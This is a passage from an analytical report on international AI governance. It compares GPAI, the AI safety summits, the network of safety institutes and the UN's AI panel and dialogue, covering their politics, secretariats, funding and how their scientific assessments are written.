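Including both the United States and China in a forum has not produced much agreement between them. Their most specific AI agreement of 2026 was bilateral. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. In July, the experts and officials whose discussion Tanner and colleagues summarise had doubted that the General Assembly would achieve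 anything of substance unless the two countries first cooperated on particular issues. These experts and officials also agreed that American engagement would improve any forum's chances. If they are right, a universal body is much more useful for spreading what the two largest powers have already accepted than for getting them to accept it.

### The American position since 2018

Donald Trump's first administration endorsed the OECD's Recommendation in 2019 and joined GPAI the next year, once the mandate was narrow enough.

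Joe Biden's administration was more willing to build institutions. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, created a national AI safety institute, and hosted the launch of the Network, which it chaired at first. At the UN, it led the General Assembly's first resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, adopted in March 2024 with more than 120 co-sponsors (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). The US and China were able to back each other's texts at the time, and a few months later the administration supported a Chinese resolution on closing the gap in access to AI between rich and poor countries (Oneindia, *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*).

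This changed within months of Trump's return in January 2025, beginning with the US refusal at Paris. In September the United States spoke out in the Security Council the day before the UN launched its dialogue, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. That autumn it also voted against a UN resolution on military AI, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. It had voted for a similar text in 2024, but its delegation now said the resolution risked creating "a global governance regime", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The proposal had hardly changed, so the change of government is by far the most likely reason for the change of vote.

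The US administration offered partners an alternative to global rules. In New Delhi, Kratsios urged other countries to build "real AI sovereignty" on American technology, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). In June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg told a Pax Silica meeting that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and proposed partnerships among free-market economies instead of a global framework, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Thirty-four other nations signed a joint statement along those lines.

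American officials nevertheless continued to attend UN meetings on AI. A senior adviser from the White House science office spoke at the UN dialogue in July, five months after her government had called it an overreach. In September Kratsios addressed the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI and warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The agreement with China on an incident channel followed within days.

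On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI's "bad elements" needed very careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which quoted the White House press pool. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) described his position as opposition to global regulation. The difference matters because "robust regulation" could also include a strict American law.

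Kratsios explained the American terms for GPAI in 2020 and warned the Security Council in 2026. Both times he set much the same condition, that governments may talk, study and share methods but the body must not acquire authority. Washington has changed how hard it tries to get that condition written in. It negotiated over GPAI for a year and then joined, but it voted against the UN bodies and sent someone to speak. On this reading, the Network, which tests models and advises evaluators, was never an obvious target.

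### Chinese and British proposals

China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance but has also begun to build its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it later that year at the Asia-Pacific summit, where the American president skipped the leaders' session. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to work together on developing their own AI capability. They tentatively plan to put its headquarters in Shanghai.

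The organisation's 29 signatories include no Western country and few African ones. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues called it more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments, and thought China had done more for poorer countries by releasing open-source models. The discussion took place in a Western forum when the organisation was a few days old. But having few African members is awkward for a body whose declared purpose is to help countries that existing initiatives left out.

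Chinese diplomats at the UN ask for much the same thing as the Group of 77. When the Assembly appointed the panel, China's delegate urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes this diplomacy as a threat to the American position. China gives up little by supporting UN bodies while the United States publicly opposes them, because it can do so without having to accept any particular control. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (Irish Times, 2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. It is less clear whether China would admit outside inspectors to its laboratories, and no UN body has the power to request such access.

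In Shenzhen, Xi also called on the United States to work with China on AI security risks and on keeping the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes. China is pursuing its aims through the UN, its own organisation and direct talks with Washington, and can focus on whichever works best.

Britain proposes to use the G20, whose members are 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union. Prime Minister Andy Burnham first described the plan in September 2026, offering Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he gave it a name, the "Manchester Compact", and a principle, that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

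- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Burnham was responding partly to a letter in which AISI warned him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Barker (2026) notes in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that the leaders' summit in Manchester is due in November 2027.

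The G20 is a sensible forum because it is far smaller than the UN and includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus, and Trump spoke against robust regulation eleven days before Burnham's announcement. Washington is most likely to object to the guardrails on incident reports and independent checks, because those are the ones that would give somebody a task. The announcement also leaves open who the independent experts would be and what would happen if a developer refused them entry. Even if Britain fails to get these guardrails adopted, it could still achieve something useful, because Burnham also offered other governments AISI's expertise, which they can accept without waiting for a compact.

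### Is good design only a symptom of support?

The positions of these governments suggest an explanation in which a body's design matters little. On this account, governments give staff, money and clear tasks to bodies whose work they already mean to use, which helps those bodies get results, and leave the others with vague mandates and volunteers. Good design and results then occur together because both come from government support, and copying the design without that support would achieve nothing.

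Political scientists have had this argument about treaties. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries which formally accepted the International Monetary Fund's rule against restricting current payments abroad tended to keep to it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that these were largely countries already willing and able to comply, so their compliance reflected who had signed up more than any effect of the commitment. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that had accepted the rule with previously similar countries that had not, and still found an effect. There are far too few AI partnerships for that kind of comparison.

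The influenza network partly supports the sceptics, because the rich countries that made up for the lost American money were already using its product. But the network also had laboratories and procedures that had been running for decades, so those countries had something to pay for.

Two AI bodies allow a rough test of whether design or politics matters more. One changed its design under the same leading governments, and the other kept roughly the same design while the politics changed.

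All G7 countries belonged to GPAI before its merger in July 2024 and still do, while China was not a member before the merger and is not one now. The merger gave GPAI the OECD's staff and a route into the OECD's policy work. If outsiders have begun to rely on GPAI's work since then, the arrival of a new great power cannot be the reason, and GPAI's design becomes a plausible explanation. According to GPAI, ministers praised the merger in February 2026 for connecting research and policy, though they represent member countries and were assessing their own body.

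The comparison is unreliable for three reasons. First, the work that ministers singled out includes a database of national AI policies and a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The OECD had started both before the merger, so GPAI may have gained some of its better products through relabelling. Second, governments were more interested in AI in 2024 than in 2020. Third, the members chose the merger themselves. If they agreed to it because they had decided that they wanted a useful body, the new design is a symptom of that decision, as the sceptics argue.

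The American change of government came six months after the merger, which makes the case even harder to interpret but also provides a little evidence. GPAI kept attracting members after its most powerful one had turned against global governance, so it did not need American enthusiasm to continue. However, the new design did not win it leaders' attention either. The Hiroshima reporting framework, one of GPAI's main projects, was updated a month before the G7's leaders met at Évian in June 2026, but Tanner and colleagues report that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process.

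The Network is the second case. It kept its mission statement and its ten members after the US administration changed in January 2025. It continued under a new name, with Britain as coordinator, and published its first best-practice document eighteen months into Trump's second term. This counts against the simplest version of the sceptics' argument, that American backing alone decides whether such a partnership works.

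Comparing the Network before and after Trump took office provides weaker evidence than it seems to, because the Network had launched only sixty days earlier. Nobody can say how it would have performed under a friendlier administration. Its design also changed when it got a new coordinator, apparently for political reasons. The other nine members still had their own reasons for taking part. The comparison shows only that the Network survived and kept publishing.

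The United States also probably still supports this kind of work. Its member institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and had similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024. According to Tanner and colleagues, an executive order in June complicated this by giving other agencies the lead on early access to frontier models and leaving the center's parent agency a consultative role. But a government that signs such agreements evidently wants the test results. The Network may have survived because the new administration disliked the word "safety" but had a use for the measurements, as the sceptics would predict.

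Two newer bodies will provide better tests because they separate design from support more sharply. The UN panel has a definite product and a fixed schedule, but the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, voted against it. Pax Silica has full US backing and grants of up to $50 million, yet several participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise could not say what it offers, since it has no public framework or roadmap. If regulators come to rely on the panel's reports while Pax Silica's partners only sign more statements, design will have mattered a good deal. The opposite result would be hard to explain without the sceptics' argument.

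## Secretariats and money

Ministers meet in these bodies for a few days a year. Between meetings, somebody has to keep the experts at work, draft the documents and pay for both. A government's spending on this routine work is better evidence of its support than its signature. GPAI has organised this work in two ways, with most of the same members, and the first helps to explain its slow start.

### GPAI's three offices

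When GPAI began in 2020, its staff worked in three offices. The OECD hosted a secretariat in Paris for meetings of member governments. Two centres supported the experts: CEIMIA in Montreal and another in Paris at Inria, the French computer science institute. Japan's communications research institute, NICT, later added a third centre in Tokyo.

Quebec offered money for an international AI organisation before anyone proposed GPAI. It announced a C$5 million grant in March 2018, according to the trade news site Cartt.ca, three months before Trudeau and Macron presented their study group. Two ministers announced the Montreal centre in September 2019, according to Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada's *Le gouvernement du Canada et le gouvernement du Québec annoncent la création* (2019). The federal government promised up to C$10 million over five years on top of Quebec's grant,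 BetaKit reported in *Canadian, Quebec governments pledge $15 million to create AI centre in Montréal*.

The centre also had work to do for its funders. According to Mila's *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence officially launched*, it would cooperate with Canada's advisory council on AI and with Quebec's AI organisations to strengthen innovation and the commercialisation of AI. Quebec gained the right to recommend experts to GPAI's working groups.

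A hypothetical project shows how the offices divided the work. Suppose some experts in 2021 wanted to study how cities could share traffic data. They would have belonged to the working group on data governance. The Montreal centre supported that group and the one on responsible AI, while the Paris centre supported the groups on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation. The experts would have chosen the problem largely by themselves. The steering committee would have put the project in the annual work plan, and the Montreal centre would have kept it on schedule. The finished report would have gone to the experts' own plenary and then appeared as the opinion of its authors. The OECD secretariat convened the governments but had no regular part in the drafting, and neither did ministries that might have used the report, such as a transport ministry in Germany or India.

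Brookings reports that two countries in effect oversaw all the substantive work. Other members thought the founders held control and felt little ownership. The OECD and research bodies elsewhere had no clear way to contribute. Canada and France had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership, and they accepted the OECD as host mainly because it simplified legal and administrative matters.

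Wyckoff's own directorate competed with the offices he describes, but the members' documents support him on this point. One of the four reform priorities they set in March 2024 was to "ensure the operations serve the Members of the partnership", according to GPAI (2024), the plan for the merger with the OECD. This suggests that the members did not think the operations already served them.

Canada and France could fairly reply that they were paying for most of the work. The other governments had joined expecting membership to be cheap, and officials in a ministry that contributes little money and no staff seldom feel that the result is theirs. Japan found one solution by funding its own centre, which gave it an institution taking part in the expert work. Few other members were likely to do the same.

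Members also could not simply send money to the centres in Montreal or Paris. Wyckoff calls it nearly impossible for one government to give money to another, and contributing to the centres meant doing that in practice. Ministries usually have a budget line for international organisations but none for a research institute that a foreign state controls. Members could therefore pay for the secretariat, which arranged meetings, much more easily than for the working groups, which produced the reports.

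Even the secretariat's income was uncertain. To attract members, the founders had let them expect that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind, such as staff time or a meeting room. Not everyone foresaw that the secretariat would need a proper budget, and the need became clear only slowly. According to Brookings, the unstable funding led to frequent staff turnover and the loss of GPAI's early momentum. The article gives no number of departures, but the mechanism is plausible. An office that does not know next year's income can offer only short contracts, and each departure removes someone who knew the experts and the delegates. GPAI was more vulnerable to such losses than most organisations because it relied on volunteers who gave a few hours a month.

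### Fees before and after the merger

By 2024 each member's contribution to the secretariat was EUR 54,000. If all 29 members had paid it, the secretariat would have had about EUR 1.57 million a year. The Montreal centre, one of two, could expect up to C$3 million a year, or roughly EUR 2 million, if its two funders spread their C$15 million evenly over five years. It may therefore have had more money than the secretariat, which served every member.

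The July 2024 merger followed failed talks over the secretariat's hosting agreement and changed how the secretariat is funded. Its money now comes mainly from the core budget of the OECD's AI programme, to which all OECD countries contribute. Members outside the OECD instead pay an annual fee, which the plan set at EUR 20,000 at first. Any member can also contribute voluntarily to a particular project.

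The eight GPAI countries outside the OECD have annual fees of EUR 20,000 each, or EUR 160,000 in total. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. The eight fees would cover 3% to 4% of the lower figure. A body funded only by fees of this size would need more than 200 members to raise $5 million a year, and the UN has 193.

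The fee is therefore more like a subscription than a share of the costs, and OECD countries pay nearly all the rest. This is probably sensible, because it cuts the membership fee by 63% for a country such as Senegal and the secretariat no longer depends on whether each member pays. The Brookings estimate is also for a body starting from nothing, whereas GPAI can use the OECD's existing lawyers, interpreters and accountants. The merger plan projected further savings from ending "two separate but overlapping Secretariats", but did not specify how many staff GPAI should have or how much of the OECD's budget should go to AI.

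The bargain also makes GPAI dependent on its host. All members have an equal say over GPAI's budget, but that budget forms part of the OECD's, which only OECD countries adopt. Brazil, for example, can help decide what GPAI does but has no vote in the organisation that employs the staff. To soften this, the plan made citizens of every GPAI member eligible for jobs in the secretariat.

The traffic study would take a different route today. The secretariat would write an outline with the relevant experts and show it to the steering group, a smaller committee of governments, centres and other participants that meets about once a month. The plenary, where all member governments sit, would then comment on the outline. The secretariat would draft the full report in consultation with the experts, and the plenary would have to approve it before it was published under both the GPAI and OECD logos. Member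 governments would see the study at least twice before publication, and each could say that the question did not interest it.

But each government can also stop the report, because the plenary decides by consensus. Under the old arrangement, an expert could publish an uncomfortable finding as a personal opinion. A report that 46 countries and the EU have accepted is likely to carry more weight in a ministry, but also to be blander.

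The merger did much less for the centres. Canada, France and Japan still fund them directly. A centre can propose a project for the common programme or run one outside it. If it runs one outside, members have three weeks to comment, the result appears under a separate, affiliated brand, and the project gets none of the partnership's budget. The OECD's money therefore supports reports, databases and events, while the practical projects that GPAI's founders had wanted still depend mostly on three national governments and whatever partners the centres can find. The Montreal centre, CEIMIA, has found money. It lists 17 ongoing applied projects and $7 million invested in projects, though these figures do not show who uses the results.

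### Hosts, national institutes and UN offices

The other bodies have no equivalent of the OECD's core budget. At the summits, the host government supplies the officials and pays for the meeting. Those officials then return to other work, and the next host assembles a new team. The Swiss communications office, OFCOM, is organising the 2027 summit. According to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*, OFCOM told a consultation in the first half of 2026 that the format, date and scope were all still open. The Swiss had been looking at how to make the summit inclusive and effective, a question that the organisers of four earlier summits must also have considered.

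One product of the summit series has lasting support. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a secretariat at AISI, so a single government provides continuity for that work while the summits change hosts.

The Network works through its members' own institutes, which are funded by their governments and would exist without it. The UK government says its role as coordinator is to help shape rigorous approaches to measurement, and its announcement mentions no common fund. The members saved some trouble by holding their December 2025 meeting in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference that many of their scientists would have attended anyway.

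This arrangement costs little and lets each institute spend its money on its own experts and computers. But the money belongs to the institutes, and any of them can move its staff to a domestic task when its minister asks. The Network's joint work gets whatever staff time is left, which may be one reason its first best-practice document took so long.

The UN panel and the UN dialogue rely on staff from existing UN offices. According to United Nations (2026), four offices form the dialogue's joint secretariat:

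- the Executive Office of the Secretary-General
- the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies
- the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for telecommunications
- UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture

The financial terms were modest from the start. In the draft resolution of July 2025 (United Nations, 2025), the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources and mandate". It also encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN would disclose and use partly to pay for delegates from developing countries to travel. The resolution that the UN adopted in August limits the dialogue to two days a year and schedules it alongside existing UN conferences. The July 2026 session took place in Geneva alongside two other UN meetings on technology.

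"Within existing resources" means that officials take on the panel and the dialogue without a new budget, and the UN was already short of cash. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* pointed to the latest funding restraints and called predictable resources a precondition for trust. Despite the shortage, the panel published its preliminary report on schedule, and the dialogue met five days later. The lack of money had a more visible effect on who could take part. Zambia's complaint about the dialogue's second session concerns the kind of cost that the draft had left to donors.

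| Body | Who works between meetings | Published sums |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI, 2020 to mid-2024 | Secretariat at the OECD; centres in Montreal and Paris, later also Tokyo | EUR 54,000 per member for the secretariat; up to C$15 million over several years for Montreal |
| GPAI since July 2024 | OECD secretariat; the same three centres | OECD core budget, plus EUR 20,000 a year from each country outside the OECD |
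| Summit series | The host's officials | No common budget; the host pays |
| The Network | Ten members' institutes, with Britain as coordinator | National budgets |

| UN panel and UN dialogue | Staff from existing UN offices | Existing resources and voluntary contributions |

The sums are hard to compare because they cover different tasks and years. The number of full-time staff working on each body would be more useful, but the founding documents mostly cover who should provide support and rarely how much.

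### Whether the summits need permanent staff

The summit series has the least staff of its own and has had the most detailed debate about whether to hire some. In January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues published a memo through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford. They consulted organisers of earlier summits and set out three options.

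In the lightest arrangement, the host continues to do most of the work, perhaps with the previous and next hosts. The G20 uses this method, which diplomats call a troika. It costs little and lets a new host change direction quickly, but records are uneven and knowledge is lost when the host's team breaks up.

The intermediate option adds a small core team that stays from one summit to the next. The host appoints the rest of the staff and keeps much of its freedom over the agenda and the guest list. The core team can grow if the summit series grows.

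A formal secretariat is the most ambitious option. It would be independent of the host, with its own staff and funding, probably inside an international organisation. It could follow up on promises between summits, which is currently nobody's job.

Velasco and colleagues recommended the core team. They also wanted governments to choose hosts two years ahead, and three successive hosts to agree on a common plan. Governments did not act on the proposal over the next eighteen months, which included summits in Paris and New Delhi. The series grew, but its secretariat was still ad hoc in July 2026, when Velasco and a partly different group of colleagues renewed the call for something more durable.

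They have good reasons to hesitate, and the 2025 memo itself contains most of them. The early summits did rather well without permanent staff, producing the Bletchley Declaration, a set of safety commitments by leading AI companies and the first edition of the Safety Report. Prime ministers and presidents put their own prestige into these meetings partly because they could shape them. If a standing office wrote the agenda, a head of government might send a junior minister instead.

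A formal secretariat would also need a host organisation, and every candidate has a drawback. China is not a member of the OECD, so the series might lose one of the two countries it most needs if the secretariat were there. The memo's example of an intermediate arrangement is the OECD's support for the G20, which it describes as controversial. A UN office would include everyone but could be difficult for the United States to accept, given its vote against the UN panel. Any host could gain influence over the summits. Governments would have to negotiate all this before the staff had done any work.

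Wyckoff objects for a different reason. In the Brookings article, which is about AI bodies in general, he argues that the many organisations already working on AI together act as a "secretariat" that provides continuity when presidencies rotate. He thinks such a network is more agile than a single new office and harder for one interest to capture. The network can provide continuity for some tasks. For example, the OECD can continue work on a reporting form after a G7 presidency has ended. But nobody tracks the commitments made at the summits.

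The early successes are also weaker evidence against having a secretariat than they seem. Velasco and colleagues note that the first hosts knew the subject of advanced AI safety unusually well and that later hosts may not. They also acknowledge that the determination of particular leaders, rather than the flexible format, may have secured the high-level attendance. A loose arrangement may therefore fail under a less expert or less committed host.

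A small core team seems to me-too modest to provoke most of these objections.

It would probably cost less than the $5 million a year that Brookings suggests for a new body, and it could begin by keeping a public list of government and company promises. The memo names cost as a drawback of the larger options but gives no figures for them. It also concedes that sustained political will matters more than any particular design.

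### Staff size, survival and performance

Research on older international organisations offers some evidence on whether more staff would help. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) examines why some organisations outlive others. Debre and Dijkstra drew a sample of 150 from a list of 534 organisations that had existed between 1815 and 2014, balanced it by region and policy field, and added prominent organisations that the draw had missed. By 2014, 36 of the 150 had died, 16 had been replaced by successors, nine had been absorbed by existing organisations, and 89 were still alive.

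Debre and Dijkstra classed an organisation as large if it had more than 50 permanent staff. They estimated how various characteristics changed the risk that an organisation would die in a given year, provided it had survived until then. They allowed for wars between members, economic decline, the balance of power and differences in how members voted at the UN.

Size was the only characteristic with a clear and consistent link to an organisation's death. In the full model for 1945 to 2014, its coefficient is −2.22, which gives a risk ratio of e^−2.22, or about 0.11. A large organisation's yearly risk of dying was therefore roughly 89% lower than a small one's. This estimate is imprecise, as its standard error of 0.86 is compatible with a reduction of about 41% to 98%. Flexible treaty clauses, which diplomats often negotiate so that an organisation can adapt, made no detectable difference to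 the risk.

Only four large organisations in the sample ceased to exist. Three, including the League of Nations, ended because of upheavals on the scale of the Second World War or the end of the Cold War. The fourth was the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, which worked on computing policy. It faced a rapidly changing field and competition from UNESCO, a situation similar to that of an AI partnership today.

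The data could exaggerate the effect, because exact staff numbers exist for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps concern those that failed. Where the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff, Debre and Dijkstra coded the organisation as small, so some forgotten organisations may have had more employees than anyone recorded. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because governments may hire many people for organisations they already intend to keep. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this and claim only that size and survival are correlated.

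Survival is also a much lower standard than having a function. An organisation counted as surviving if it had at least three members, held a plenary every ten years and kept a secretariat with an address. A stalled body could meet all these conditions for decades. The summit series would not qualify for the data because it has no permanent secretariat. The data also include only nine absorbed organisations, too few to reliably test cases like GPAI's merger.

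Performance is closer to what matters here. The political scientist Ranjit Lall, who later co-wrote both Oxford Martin memos, compared the performance of 53 international organisations in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017). Most of them worked in fields such as development, health and humanitarian aid. He measured performance using assessments by the British, Australian, Danish, Dutch and Swedish governments, which covered whether an organisation achieved its goals, spent money well and responded to the people it dealt with.

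Lall wanted to know whether organisations do better when their staff can act independently of member governments. He scored each one on six points:

- whether staff propose policies
- whether staff draft the budget
- whether staff prepare the agenda of the governing body
- whether members decide by majority or unanimously
- what share of contributions comes from sources other than states
- what share of total income the organisation earns itself

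He scored how much freedom each organisation's staff had, once under its formal rules and once in practice, using the organisations' financial accounts and a survey of their heads. The two scores correlated only weakly (0.35) and differed after rounding in almost four-fifths of cases, so the formal rules were a poor guide to the freedom staff had in practice.

Lall found that independence in practice was associated with better performance in five of six statistical models, while independence on paper had no significant association with it in any of them. The number of staff had no significant association with performance either, once Lall controlled for independence in practice. Each extra point of independence in practice was associated with a score about 0.11 higher on the average of all five governments' ratings, which runs from 0 to 1.

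Two UN food agencies illustrate the result. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP) each had about 4,000 staff, nearly universal membership and a mandate to improve food security. Among 50 organisations, the WFP had the eighth-highest rating and the FAO the fifth-lowest. The FAO's director-general formally proposes the programme and sets the agenda, but committees of government delegates do most of this in practice. They nearly always decide by consensus, even where the rules call for a vote.

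Lall recognises that independence may result from good performance, since governments may reward a successful organisation by leaving it alone. He tried to address this by using the technical complexity of an organisation's work to predict its independence, and the result held. But this method assumes that complexity affects performance only through independence, which he says nobody can verify. The heads of organisations may also have overstated how much their own staff decide. In a later book, Lall describes how officials discreetly build and keep this independence.

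These findings suggest that an AI body should not be judged by its terms of reference alone. GPAI's 2024 rules let the secretariat draft outlines and reports, which would raise its score on Lall's scale, though the consensus rule would not. It matters more whether delegates keep or rewrite the secretariat's drafts, and the rules cannot determine that. The Network may be better placed to act independently than its lack of common staff suggests. Few diplomats have the expertise to dispute how a laboratory tests a model, and Lall found that technical work of this kind is associated with greater independence.

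His scale fits AI less well on funding. On it, income from companies and foundations counts as a source of independence, because governments cannot threaten to withdraw it. But the UN panel assesses AI companies' products, so a large donation from one of them would replace dependence on governments with dependence on a company whose products it assesses. Publishing donors' names, as the draft resolution proposed, would make that dependence visible but would not remove it.

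The Oxford Martin proposal for the summits also looks weaker in light of Lall's own results. A core team of perhaps a dozen people would be far smaller than the size that Debre and Dijkstra associate with survival. It would preserve records and remind governments of their promises, and both are worth paying for. But under the 2025 plan each host would keep final authority over its summit's deliverables, so the team would have little of the independence that Lall associates with good performance.

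## Scientific assessments and who uses them

A scientific assessment summarises existing research for decision-makers who cannot read it all. Independence matters even more for an assessment than for a secretariat, because readers who suspect that governments edited the findings have little reason to trust them. Two international assessments cover AI: the Safety Report and the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026. Scientists decide the final text of both. It is much harder to establish whether governments use the findings.

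### How the Safety Report comes about

The countries at Bletchley Park agreed in November 2023 to support a report on the state of the science of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it and offered to provide its secretariat. He was to summarise existing research, make no policy recommendations and publish before the next summit. From the start, the report's intended readers included the UN advisory body, the OECD and GPAI.

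Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair, Yoshua Bengio, picks the writers and senior advisers and has final authority over the scope and wording. Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which each country invited to Bletchley nominates one member. The EU and the UN also have seats, and the OECD gained one later. The panel meets at least twice while a report is being prepared and comments on drafts. If members disagree, Bengio and the secretariat look for wording that everyone can accept, and he decides if they find none. A member who still objects can ask for a footnote or an appendix recording the dissent, but governments cannot make the writers change the text.

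The nominees are academics, officials and executives. The UK government's July 2025 membership list, *International AI Safety Report*, includes a professor from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, France's national coordinator for AI, a Sony executive from Japan and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. Members review the report and agree to share and promote its findings in their own countries.

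Those rules formally covered only the first report, but Bengio's team had much the same freedom in the second. Planning ran from February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, to July, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). More than 30 people then wrote the report under lead writers Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft went to the government nominees, the senior advisers, civil society groups, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies make the systems under assessment, so they have both useful knowledge and an interest in the result. The writers accepted the comments they thought appropriate.

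The secretariat for that edition had 14 named members, nine from AISI and five from Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. They organised the reviews and helped make the text suitable for policymakers, but had no authority over its conclusions.

The reports have followed the summit schedule. Bengio's team finished an interim version in May 2024 for the Seoul summit, the first full report in January 2025 for Paris, and the second in February 2026 for New Delhi. The original plan promised the first full report by the end of 2024, so that report was about a month late.

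The field moved too fast for a yearly report, so the team published two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025. The second (Bengio 2025, in *International AI Safety Report 2025*) had 69 authors and covered technical safeguards and risk management. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* quotes Bengio's aim of giving decision-makers "timely updates" before the next full edition. Even the full editions age quickly. The February 2026 edition reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By the end of the year, agents were often completing tasks that take a day or more.

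### Forty experts and three months

The UN panel had a more elaborate selection process and a much shorter deadline. Guterres recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years, with the United States voting against. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists two members each from China, Germany and the United States and one each from 34 other countries.

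The members include computer scientists, economists, a philosopher and a journalist, and nearly half are women. They elected as co-chairs Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. As UN "experts on mission", all 40 have promised not to accept instructions from any government. They write the text themselves, unlike the Safety Report's advisers.

The panel first met in March 2026. It met in person once, for three days, and online more than 60 times. According to a United Nations transcript, Ressa told reporters at the launch that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half. The co-chairs answered questions from member states in New York on 19 June, but the panel's account of its process does not mention governments commenting on a draft. The account leaves wider consultation with outside experts for later reports.

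The UN's technology office coordinates the secretariat, and nine rapporteurs came from UN agencies and departments. Three drafters and editors came from the UN University. They answer to the panel's members on content and to the university only on administrative matters, to protect the panel's independence.

The General Assembly's plan to run the panel largely within existing resources proved too optimistic. The secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without support from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic funder. None of the four is a large AI company, so the panel has so far avoided the worst conflict of interest.

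The findings cover seven subject areas:

- AI science and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic effects
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

In the governance chapter, for example, the panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument and finds that they rarely include a measure of whether they work, but it does not recommend any particular one. It also does not cover military AI, which its mandate excludes.

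According to its disclaimer, the text represents "a broad consensus" and no panel member has to endorse every point. Ressa described it as "the minimum we all agree on" and the floor of the panel's concern. Her description suggests that every claim had unanimous support, while the disclaimer allows a member to reject some of them. The difference matters to a ministry that wants to know whether a particular warning is uncontroversial. Britain had raised this issue in February, when it asked the panel to publish its rules for handling disagreement.

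### The step both reports leave out

The IPCC influenced both reports, as it had the Canadian and French proposal that became GPAI. The UK government said the Safety Report's guiding principles drew on the IPCC's best practice, and Bengio wrote in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the panel had inspired his report. Unlike the IPCC's reports, neither requires governments to approve the text.

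At the IPCC, governments agree on the outline of a report before anyone writes it. They and observer organisations nominate authors, and an elected bureau selects them. Outside experts comment on the first draft, then experts and governments comment on the second. Finally, government delegates meet with the authors and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors check that the wording still matches the full chapters, which governments accept without editing line by line.

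| Stage | Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Britain, with support from the countries at Bletchley | General Assembly | Member governments |
| Choice of authors | The chair | Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints | Governments and observers nominate, an elected bureau selects |
| Comments on drafts | Government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society | Mainly the members themselves, for the first report | Outside experts, then experts and governments |
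| Final wording | The chair and writers | The panel, by broad consensus | Governments approve the summary line by line |
| Rhythm | About once a year, with updates | Once a year, with briefs on single themes | Full assessment every five to seven years |

Line-by-line approval is slow, and governments can use it to remove content from a summary. In 2014, for example, they removed charts of emissions by country income group from the IPCC's summary on cutting emissions. But a government that has approved a sentence can hardly dispute it in the next round of climate talks, and the summary's authors can remind it of its approval.

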